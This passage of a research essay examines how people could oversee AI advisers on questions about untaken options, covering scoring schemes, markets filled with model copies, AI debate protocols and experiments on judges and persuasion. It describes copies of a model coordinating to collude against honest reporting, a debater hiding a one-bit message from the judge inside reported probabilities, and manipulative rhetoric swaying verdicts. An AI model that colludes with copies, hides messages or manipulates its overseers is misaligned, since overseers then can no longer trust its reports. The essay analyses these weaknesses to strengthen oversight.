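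An adviser who gave the correct effects, 8.4% for a delay and 14% for a release, would fail the same check if someone treated those figures as prices for bets that can be cancelled. A trader could buy a $1 contract on an incident for 10.2 cents, sell a $1 contract conditional on each option for 8.4 and 14 cents, and hedge by buying a contract that pays 5.6 cents if there is a delay. The trader would make about 2.3 cents whatever happened. Training an adviser to avoid such losses could teach it to replace the right answer with the wrong one, unless the questions are clearly about effects.

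Checks designed for effects can do better. An adviser who says that a fifth of launches have a warning, and that delaying leaves a 30% risk of an incident with a warning and 3% without, must put the risk under a forced delay at 8.4%. An answer of 21.7% would contradict its other answers. But this check works only if the adviser recognises the warning as a confounder. If it has never heard of the warning, the records and logic alone allow the risk under a forced delay to be anything from 5.6% to 79.6%. Of the 10,000 launches, 564 had an incident after a delay, and those would still have one if managers delayed every launch. Anywhere from none to all of the 7,400 launches that went ahead at once might also have had an incident if delayed.

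### When the forecasters are copies

An AI developer can run a thousand copies of its adviser at little cost, and could use them to fill both teams in reciprocal scoring or every place in a self-resolving market. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people, because one copy can predict another's forecast almost perfectly without knowing anything about incidents. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, it gave the same answer every time in 95% of cases.

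Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time, so a unanimous answer is wrong only about 1.5% of the time. If the advisers are copies that always make the same errors, a unanimous answer is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single adviser's answer.

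The proof behind the self-resolving market also fails when forecasters share errors, because it requires each forecaster to bring separate information. Ten copies of a model that have read the same safety report add no more information than one copy. A developer could give each copy different documents, but the copies would still interpret them the same way. If the model tends to mistake the correlation between delays and incidents for a causal effect, every copy will make that mistake. Markets open to anyone have a related weakness. Brown and McCormick point out that, without a way to identify traders, such a market can count only the last k trades, which might all come from one person.

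Copies could also coordinate without communicating. Karger and colleagues worry that friends on opposite teams might agree on a number, and suggest keeping the teams anonymous. Anonymity would stop friends from conferring, but a copy can work out what another copy will do by considering what it would do itself. The guarantee of honesty is also weaker for copies, because an equilibrium only ensures that nobody gains by changing strategy alone, and copies that reason identically change together. The two testers would each score −0.34 by always saying "no fault" and −0.63 by being honest. If a developer trains one model to play both testers, each update changes both players, so training could well settle on always saying "no fault".

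The self-resolving market still rewards shared overconfidence, although it removes the reward for repeating one forecast. The payments for successive changes add up to the payment for a single change from the opening forecast to the last paid one. If a market opens at 50% and honest forecasters move it to 8%, where it closes, they earn about 0.41 in total. Copies that all move towards certainty that there will be no incident can earn up to 0.69, whatever the true risk. Copies can count on each other to follow, unlike a single honest forecaster among strangers.

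Using different models reduces these problems, and some evidence suggests that different models can learn from each other. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on mathematics problems without showing them the answers. The models respond in turn, each seeing the earlier responses, and the last response becomes the reference. The method measures how much each earlier model's response raises the probability that model assigns to the reference. The model then trains on its own response, with a smaller update if the response raised that probability a lot. The order changes between rounds so that each model can go last.

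Average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points on simultaneous equations, 2.2 on harder competition-style problems and 4.3 on arithmetic word problems. These gains are modest, and they levelled off as training continued. It isn't obvious why a model should improve by training hardest on the responses that fit the reference least. Feng and colleagues deliberately chose different models, citing earlier work in which gains were limited when the model producing an answer was similar to the model checking it.

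Rewarding agreement suits mathematics because a sum has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so models that agree have often found the right one. On the effects of policies, different models may share the same wrong answer because they learned from much of the same text. The models in He's test, for example, usually got the effect of daycare fines wrong. The intuitive answer is that fines reduce lateness, and a reward for agreement would probably have reinforced it.

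## What debaters can and cannot refute in a claim about an untaken option

Advisers who earn rewards for agreeing have no reason to correct a mistake they share. In a debate, either of them can win by exposing it. This favours honesty if three things are true:

1. A false claim contains a flaw, such as a wrong fact or a bad inference.
2. The opponent can find the flaw.
3. The judge can recognise the flaw once the opponent points it out.

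Together they would make it harder to lie than to refute a lie, as Irving and colleagues require. Heckett (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, states a looser version of this hope, that the side that is right will generally have more and better arguments. In one example, two economists submit historical cases to a politician, who checks that each case supports the side that submitted it. The contest is meant to reveal which economist had more cases to choose from.

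Counting cases would mislead the managers in the release example. Delaying a launch makes it safer, yet 7,504 of the 10,000 earlier launches fit the view that delays are dangerous, with either an incident after a delay or no incident after an immediate release. Only 2,496 fit the opposite view. The debaters therefore have to argue about what the cases show, not just how many there are on each side.

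### A debate about the delay

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating a launch in front of a manager who can open a few files. Alice argues for releasing now, and Bob argues for a delay. Alice first points out that in earlier launches, incidents followed 21.7% of delays and only 6.2% of immediate releases. Bob accepts both figures but says that managers mostly delayed after a private test had warned them of a fault, so the delayed launches were more dangerous to begin with.

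Alice can't answer this by repeating her figures, so she asks whether anyone recorded the warnings. If someone did, Bob opens the test log and sorts the launches by whether they had a warning. Delaying turns out to be safer in both groups. The judge can check some entries and the arithmetic, and Alice loses unless she can name another factor that reverses the result again.

If nobody recorded the warnings, Bob has no data to support his explanation. Alice can then ask how strong his hidden factor would have to be. In the record, delayed launches look 3.5 times as risky as immediate ones. If delaying has no effect and the warnings explain the whole gap, warnings must be at least 3.5 times as common among delayed launches as among immediate ones, and launches with a warning must be at least 3.5 times as risky as launches without one. If either figure is lower, the warnings can't explain the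 whole gap, however high the other figure is. Statisticians have used this argument since the 1950s dispute over smoking and lung cancer.

The true figures are far above both minimums. Warnings were about 26 times as common among delayed launches as among the others, and launches with a warning were ten times as risky as those without one. These two facts would make delays look 5.8 times as risky even if delaying did nothing. Delaying removes two fifths of the risk, so delays look 3.5 times as risky (0.6 × 5.8).

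Without the log, Bob can't show any of this. He might offer managers' recollections of why they delayed a dozen launches, and Alice might reply that people remember dramatic warnings and forget routine delays. The judge would then have to estimate a number that nobody recorded, and neither debater could prove the other's estimate wrong. Bob can still show that Alice's figures don't establish that delaying is dangerous, but he may not have the evidence to establish that delaying is safer.

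### Faults that an opponent can expose

An opponent can expose several kinds of fault without knowing what the untaken option would have led to:

- A false fact. Alice says that no delayed launch ever had a warning, and Bob opens the log at one that did.
- A wrong base rate. Alice assumes that half of all launches had a warning, but the log has warnings for only a fifth.
- An ignored confounder. Bob names a factor that influenced both the managers' choice and the outcome, and finds it in the records.
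- A contradiction. Alice argues that three months of testing would have missed the fault, then says that the developer's testers always find such faults within weeks.
- Overconfidence. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack weak evidence only if the debater has overstated it.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, explain how an opponent can expose faults in a debater's broad claim. In their example, the debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can look at only one pixel. One debater says that a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. They continue until one of them contradicts their own answer, contradicts something they said earlier, or makes a claim so specific that the judge can check it with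 one pixel. Kovařík and Carey think that holding debaters to their earlier statements is critical to the success of debate. They are less hopeful about questions such as which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial, where they think a compelling lie might defeat the correct answer.

Exposing one of these faults removes a reason to believe a claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. A false claim may also have none of these faults.

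### Two explanations that fit every record

Suppose the developer released immediately, an incident followed, and Alice and Bob debate whether a delay would have prevented it. Alice defends model A from the earlier example, in which the incident would have happened anyway, and Bob defends model B, in which testing would have prevented it. If one of these models is true, one debater is wrong, but both models predict the same results for any trial of releases and delays.

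Kovařík and Carey's mathematics shows where this leaves an ideal judge. In one version of their model, each argument reveals a fact that counts as independent evidence, and the judge updates by Bayes' rule. A fact w changes the judge's log-odds for model B by

log [ P(w | model B) / P(w | model A) ].

For any trial result, the two probabilities are equal, so the ratio is one and its logarithm is zero. A judge who starts 80% confident in model B will still be 80% confident after a hundred rounds.

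Another of their examples has the same structure as model B. The answer depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even, and each feature is equally likely to be present or absent. The judge's estimate stays at 50% until she has seen every feature, because any unseen feature could reverse the answer. Kovařík and Carey prove that N rounds are enough if the answer depends on N features or fewer, since an honest debater can then reveal them all. More rounds wouldn't help Alice and Bob, because the feature they need isn't in the trial records. They would need an investigation that traced the incident to its cause.

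A debater could instead argue that the records don't settle the question. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward justified admissions of ignorance, and an opponent can refute an unjustified one. Here, a single fact that is more likely under one model than under the other would be enough to refute it. If nobody can produce such a fact, the admission should win. Irving and colleagues warn that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Developers would notice debaters who constantly pleaded ignorance, but they might miss unjustified confidence if opponents couldn't win by pointing it out.

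### Flaws that debaters can't find and judges don't recognise

Even when a false claim contains a flaw, the opponent may be unable to find it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes arguments with many parts in which both debaters know that at least one part is wrong, but neither knows which. Suppose Alice's answer depends on how she classified 5,000 old test reports, and both debaters can tell from experience that the result must be wrong. The judge can't check that impression, so Bob has to name a report that Alice misclassified. If there is only one, he has a 1 in 5,000 chance of picking it.

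*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on a newer protocol designed to make such arguments a losing strategy. One AI breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other gives each claim a probability, so it doesn't have to find the bad one. The protocol gives an answer only if small changes in these probabilities wouldn't change the conclusion, so it might often give none when the managers compare two options with similar risks.

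*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) goes further, with a protocol in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. If a claim is incorrect, the opponent can efficiently find a flawed sub-claim to show the judge. The protocol requires putting about ρ^d questions to the judge, where d is the number of levels of sub-claims and ρ is roughly the number of separate ways errors at one level could overturn the claim above. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1,024 questions. The paper also shows that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do better.

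Claims about untaken options give a dishonest debater another way to hide a flaw. Describing what would have followed a delay in effect means simulating three months that never happened. If chance plays no part in the simulation, two debaters can check it by repeated halving, a method described by Irving and colleagues. Alice, who makes the claim, states the situation at the end and at the midpoint. Bob, her opponent, says which half contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half until they disagree about a single step. If chance does play a part, Alice can pick the chance outcomes that suit her. Suppose she describes twelve weeks in which each week's events have an 80% chance, given what came before. No single week looks suspicious, but the whole story has only a 7% chance. Bob can respond with an equally plausible story that ends differently. That is good evidence that such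 stories can't settle the question, but Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a fair account.

The judge may also fail to recognise a flaw even when an opponent points it out. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that training tends to leave AI systems with the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. When the question concerns an untaken option, no later outcome will reveal what the judge missed.

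Judges also have to combine evidence, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* raises doubts about whether debate has a good way to do this when the pieces are correlated. Suppose ten delayed launches ended in incidents because they all used the same faulty component. A judge who considers them one at a time might count them as ten separate reasons to distrust delays.

### What a formal proof of debate certifies

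Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that the honest side can win under stated conditions. For this they need an exact definition of the right answer, and they define it as the output of a specified procedure with access to an oracle. The procedure is a list of instructions, which can be in ordinary language. The oracle is the source of basic answers that the procedure can look up but not compute, such as a person's judgment, a search result or a sensor reading. The simplest version works like this:

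1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down every step, including what she predicts the oracle would say.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, consulting the oracle at most once. Alice wins if the step is correct, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps is wrong, and Bob can find it by carrying out the procedure himself. If she has followed the instructions, Bob has no error to find. The judge consults the oracle no more often for a long procedure than for a short one. The honest debater does little more work than the procedure requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the method "doubly efficient" because it saves effort for both the judge and the honest debater.

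When the oracle is a group of people, its answers will vary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, with instructions to leave out studies that have clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves out a particular study and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would see such a flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw. Both debaters also contribute to the random numbers that determine the outcomes of chance events, so Alice can't choose those outcomes as she could in the story about the twelve weeks.

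In this version, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time if the procedure itself gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time. The judge's work depends on how sensitive the procedure is to the oracle. If a change of at most δ in the oracle's probabilities always changes the procedure's chance of answering "yes" by less than Kδ, the judge needs

192 × (150K)² × ln 100

samples from the oracle. That is about 20 million when K is 1. The constants seem to have been chosen for the proof rather than for practice, but the judge would need far fewer samples before anyone could use human raters.

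The proof works for any oracle, as it must, because nobody can write out a person's judgment as a formula. Mathematicians have powerful methods for checking the work of a single untrusted AI, but these methods rewrite the whole problem as algebra, so they fail when part of it is a black box. Competition between two debaters avoids this problem. But because the proof works for any oracle, it also works for one that is consistently wrong.

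The guarantee holds even if the procedure is a bad one. If the managers ask the debaters to compare the raw incident rates after delays and after immediate releases, an honest debater will win by reporting that delays are riskier. If they ask for rates adjusted for the warnings, an honest debater will win by reporting that delays are safer. Debate certifies both results, but only the second can match what would happen if someone forced a delay, and it does so only if warnings are the sole confounder and the oracle identifies them correctly.

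Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let Alice propose and justify the procedure, with instructions to check that every step of her justification is clearly correct. Bob could object that she left out the warnings. But the judge would settle his objection by asking raters whether the omission is a mistake, so the answer would depend on how well the raters understand confounding.

The judge could use a series of randomised launches as an oracle for the average effect of delaying, by sampling from it repeatedly. But no oracle can supply the outcome of a particular delay that never happened. The judge can only ask people what they think would have followed, so the debate can certify only what they would say.

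### When the oracle is wrong

Buhl and colleagues keep these questions separate in their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They compare debate with an imaginary process, M, that works through every possible argument and counterargument and asks simulated human judges about each line of reasoning. They then need to show both that debate gives nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers are mostly true. They argue indirectly because people can't check the AI's answers against the truth.

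A mathematical proof could show that debate matches M, but whether M's answers are true depends partly on the judges. Random errors should cancel out during training, so Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about systematic ones. They suggest comparing human judgments with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but they acknowledge that judges who do well there may not do well on questions that nobody can verify. Their sketch also covers only settings in which a few mistakes can't do much harm, which excludes decisions about whether to release a dangerous model, where a single mistake could do serious harm.

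*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a debate protocol that tolerates some systematic errors. One debater, Bob, may rewrite the oracle's answers to at most a small fraction ε of questions. The other, Alice, can win only if her argument still holds after the most damaging changes he could make. One difficulty is deciding which questions to count when measuring that fraction. People who are wrong about 1% of everyday questions might be wrong about most of the strange ones that debaters choose to ask.

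A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers for comparison. Developers could also raise ε until the system stopped being useful, then reduce it a little. A better team would catch careless mistakes, but it would miss an error its members share, such as failing to account for a private warning none of them has heard of.

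### What a verdict could mean

People can accept the theorems about debate and still disagree about what a verdict on an untaken option means. On one view, the right answer is whatever the judge would conclude after ideal reflection, having heard every relevant argument. This view suits questions like how to draft laws and contracts, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues begin and for which they define correctness by human judgment. It also has some appeal for counterfactuals, since deciding which possible world is nearest requires judgment.

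But whether three months of testing would have caught a particular fault depends on the fault and the tests. A judge could hear every argument anyone can make and still get this wrong if nobody has the decisive fact. In the dispute between models A and B, an ideal judge with only trial data would suspend judgment. On this view, the dispute would then have no right answer, even though an investigator might find one the following week.

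A more modest view is that debate can only test causal models. Each debater says which factors matter and how they are connected, and the opponent looks for omissions and false assumptions. The managers end up with a conditional conclusion, for example that a delay would lower the risk if warnings are the only confounder. They know what it depends on, so they can revise it if they discover another confounder. However, several models may remain unrefuted, and the managers will still have to choose between them. One of these may be a bad model that remains only because neither debater thought of the right objection.

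Sceptics doubt that debate can ground such answers at all. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that if debaters care only about winning and can say anything without penalty, the judge can't be sure of doing better with the debate than without it. In the bad case, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, the debaters' messages carry no information, so the judge is right to ignore them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports encouraging early results but still leaves open whether weighing opposing versions of the facts eventually leads to the truth.

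The babbling result applies less well when the judge can check what the debaters say. Bob's sorted test log should persuade even a judge who trusts neither debater. The result applies much better once the debaters run out of facts she can check, and in the dispute between models A and B they never had any checkable facts that would help. The modest view therefore seems the most defensible. On that view, we credit debate with exposing Alice's bad inference about delays, but we don't assume that a verdict between two surviving models means anything.

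### When winning doesn't depend on the truth

Training can continue even if the judge has no idea who is right. Suppose models A and B are equally likely, but the judge finds stories about testing more convincing, so she decides 70% of the time that a delay would have prevented the incident, whichever model is true. A debater who somehow knew the truth and always argued for it would win 70% of debates when model B is true and 30% when model A is true, averaging 50%. A debater who always argued that a delay would have prevented the incident would win 70%. Training would therefore teach both debaters to give that answer every time.

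More generally, if the verdict depends only on the argument and is independent of the truth, then

P(win | argument, truth) = P(win | argument).

The truth no longer affects the reward, so training favours whichever argument persuades the judge most often.

Verdicts that partly track the truth may not fix this. Suppose the judge decides that a delay would have prevented the incident 90% of the time when model B is true and 70% of the time when model A is true. Her verdicts contain some information about which model is true, but an honest debater would win only 60% of debates, the average of 90% and 30%, while a debater who always argued for prevention would win 80%. In this example, honesty wins more often than always arguing the same side only if the true side wins more than half the time under each model.

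Developers couldn't detect the problem from the verdicts alone. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions without known answers, so it could study persuasion but couldn't measure the judge's accuracy. It warns that poor training signals on such questions could amplify biases or sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

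Defenders of debate can reply that developers should calibrate judges on questions that do resolve. Developers could stage debates about the average results of randomised trials, or about past incidents whose causes investigators later found, and compare the judges' verdicts with the known answers. If a judge accepted false stories about testing 70% of the time, the developer could train her, replace her or correct for her bias.

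This is a good reply if the practice questions are similar enough to the real ones. But incidents that investigators can explain may be different, because they probably left clearer evidence. A judge could learn to rely on that evidence and have no basis for a decision when it is missing. Calibration also requires known correct answers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that an earlier model assumed the debaters would settle on the correct answer. Its own model measures mistakes against the truth, which theorists can specify in advance but managers asking about an untaken option cannot. If the only evidence is trial data that fit models A and B equally well, practice will not help a judge choose between them.

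### What else the judge learns

Even a judge who always reaches the correct verdict can be influenced in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many honest ways to win and can choose among them for reasons other than winning. In their example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause.

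Bob could do the same in the debate about the release. To show that delays prevent incidents, he could pick cases where an outside testing firm caught the fault and leave out equally good cases where the developer's own staff caught it. The managers would be right to delay, but they might also hire the firm for no good reason.

Holland and colleagues measure this freedom in the doubly-efficient protocol. Their debater encodes a hidden one-bit message by shifting every probability it reports up or down by a small amount Δ. The opponent and the judge must allow for sampling error, so they can't reliably catch very small shifts. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is 150K rounded up, the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But the information the judge could extract about the message grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it levels off.

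When K is 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after almost six million steps. The formula leaves out constant factors, but it suggests that sending even one bit this way would be slow. The result matters mainly as a proof that correct verdicts don't prevent hidden influence. Debaters who use ordinary language have much more freedom, since they can choose which true facts to mention, how to frame them and what order to put them in.

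As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over the last W steps as well as the error in any single step. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a constant shift, so the smallest shift the opponent can catch falls in proportion to 1/√W. An honest debater defending a true answer still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose shift is large enough to catch wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work as W grows.

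This check would not catch Bob's selective use of cases, because every case he cites is genuine. Alice could tell the managers about the cases he left out, but those cases also show that delays prevent incidents, so mentioning them would only help Bob win.

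## What experiments on argument and foresight can show

An experimenter has to know the right answer to measure how often debate leads a judge to it. Three experiments with human judges come closest to managers' disputes over policies. In all three, someone had written down the right answer before the debaters began.

### Debates with an answer key

Rahman and colleagues used 121 COVID-19 claims, some about measures such as masks, and had experts' verdicts on all of them. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a claim over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. The judges gave 448 verdicts after debates and another 448 after hearing a single adviser argue for one side.

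Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. When a judge started out right and the adviser argued for the wrong side, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time. Judges with mainstream views benefited most from having an opponent present, and were 15 points more accurate after debates than after hearing one adviser. Among sceptical judges the difference was under five points, which could be chance. Judges were also overconfident after debates. Their stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.231, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

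Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, looked more closely at judges' prior beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners. They recruited 507 people, about half of whom began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three short turns per copy, and each person judged only one debate.

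Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who judged a debate alone, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard a single adviser. The debate percentages are consistent with 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people. The rise is fairly good evidence that debate corrected some first guesses. But with so few people, the margin of error around 57.6% is about ten points either way, so these judges may have done no better than chance. Combining several people's verdicts worked better, with a majority vote right 62.5% of the time and a vote weighted by confidence right 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again added nothing.

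AI judges had done well in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, where those with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance. The larger models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so there was little for it to correct.

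Panels of AI judges did worse when every judge was a copy of the same model. In panels of seven copies, minority judges with the right answer gave it up during discussion 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. A developer that replaces human judges with copies of one model should therefore expect discussion to spread errors as well as correct them.

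In the third experiment, Liu and colleagues found that manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 points. The experiment used four detective stories, so each story's writer had decided who was guilty. The researchers generated 68 debates about the stories, and 369 people each judged one debate. In 64 of the debates, one side used padding, jargon, a logical fallacy or an early suggestion meant to anchor the judge. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had already swayed at least one AI judge, so less carefully selected rhetoric might have a smaller effect.

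Only 30% of judges could say which side had used the manipulation, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Speaking order mattered more than the rhetoric did. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Among judges who explained their verdict, those who mentioned physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This fits the view that debate works best when the judge has facts to check, although good judges may simply be more likely to notice evidence.

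### Claims without an answer key

At least one experiment has used questions with no correct answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* began with 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers kept the 145 on which four AI models gave stable answers across rewordings. They recorded each model's own answer, told the model that the judge was someone likely to disagree with it, and let it choose which side to argue.

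Models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to favour. They were more persuasive when they argued for their own answer, but a different AI model rated their arguments for the opposite answer as clearer and more relevant. When the debaters took turns, the AI judge favoured whoever spoke second, whereas Liu and colleagues' human judges favoured whoever spoke first.

Debaters did better when they argued for the answer they believed, which gives some support to the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But this shows only that verdicts followed the debaters' beliefs. If the debaters share a mistake, as most of the models in He's test did about daycare fines, the verdicts will follow it.

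### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants disagreed about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. Nobody will know the answer for decades. The "concerned" group had 11 specialists, and the sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists. For eight weeks they read, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

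The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Not all of this small movement was due to argument. Of six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because of the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants forecast that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of more than twenty.

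The law of total probability helps explain why even a good question narrows the gap between the two groups' forecasts so little. The forecasts a person would make after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is, must average to their forecast today. If both groups gave the same probability to a positive finding, neither could expect the difference between their forecasts to shrink on average. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about what the evaluator will find.

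Suppose the concerned group thinks a positive finding is 60% likely, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 22% after one and 17% otherwise. The sceptics think a positive finding is 10% likely, and would put the risk at 0.3% after one and 0.1% otherwise. Weighted by each group's probabilities, these figures average to the groups' final forecasts of 20% and 0.12%. An observer who thinks a positive finding is 35% likely, halfway between the two groups, would expect the gap between their forecasts to shrink from 19.9 percentage points to 18.6.

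Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven others extinct. They could hear the same arguments and still disagree, like two judges who start with different confidence in models A and B. They were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm of some kind within a thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Part of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would cause harm and what kind.

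This stalemate is good evidence that capable people can argue carefully for weeks without agreeing, but much weaker evidence about debate as an oversight method. There were only 22 participants, the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, and they had to persuade each other rather than an undecided judge. The stalemate also doesn't show that either side argued badly. Even reaching 2100 safely would do little to settle the disagreement, because it would favour a forecast of 0.12% over one of 20% by only about 1.25 to 1.

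AI systems also have trouble anticipating which questions their own forecasts will differ on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as a question on which a model's separate forecasts of the same event differ, and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. The researchers had models repeatedly forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus. They then checked the cruxes a model named in advance against those they found by comparing its forecasts in pairs. The two lists overlapped less than if the researchers had pooled all the cruxes and split them at random. The models named topics that mattered, such as an airline's cash reserves in a question about its bankruptcy, but their forecasts generally didn't differ on those topics.

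Small models such as GPT-5.4-nano did much of the forecasting, so stronger models may know their own cruxes better. For now, overseers who want to know what an adviser's answer depends on should probably ask for the answer several times and compare the reasoning. Reber and colleagues found that reading a single answer helped but missed many cruxes.

### How far an AI can move a judge

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people to measure persuasion, regardless of who was right. In the first three, an AI or a human tried to persuade someone of a position on British policy in a text conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. They raised agreement by 8.3 percentage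 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, reduced the debaters' disadvantage but didn't remove it. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

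The people in these experiments heard only one side, so they were closer to hearing a single adviser than to judging a debate. In a debate, two equally persuasive AIs might offset each other's influence. The judge would still have to check their claims, though, and nobody can check hundreds of words of new claims every few seconds. Short, slow turns would help, but they would also leave an honest debater less room to explain a complicated confounder.

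### Forecasting a trial before its results

Randomised trials reveal the average effect of a policy, so once the results are in, researchers can score anyone who forecast it.

People are moderately good at predicting the results of social science studies. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect. Experts in a study's field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

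Language models now predict the results of some kinds of experiment at least as well as people do. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would answer questions in 70 survey experiments, then calculated 469 treatment effects from its answers. These predictions were about as accurate as pooled forecasts from people, and remained so for studies that came out after GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. Correlations were lower for 15 megastudies, very large experiments that test many treatments at once.

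GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley. This error can affect a decision even if the model ranks the options correctly. In the release example, a forced delay lowers the risk of an incident by 5.6 percentage points. An adviser that estimated 11 points would correctly call the delay safer, but it might persuade managers to give up three months of revenue for too small a benefit.

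Newer models seem to exaggerate much less. In Vivalt's test on economics experiments, when Opus 4.8, Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra forecast one effect to be 0.10 standard deviations larger than another, the reported effect was on average 0.086 to 0.090 larger. On the papers released since May, Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.030 for GPT-5.1.

Vivalt also predicted the result of each older study of a development programme from other studies of the same programme and outcome. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations, compared with 0.053 for Astra on the new experiments. The comparison is rough because the two sets of studies differ, but it suggests that a model can sometimes predict better than a simple average of past evidence.

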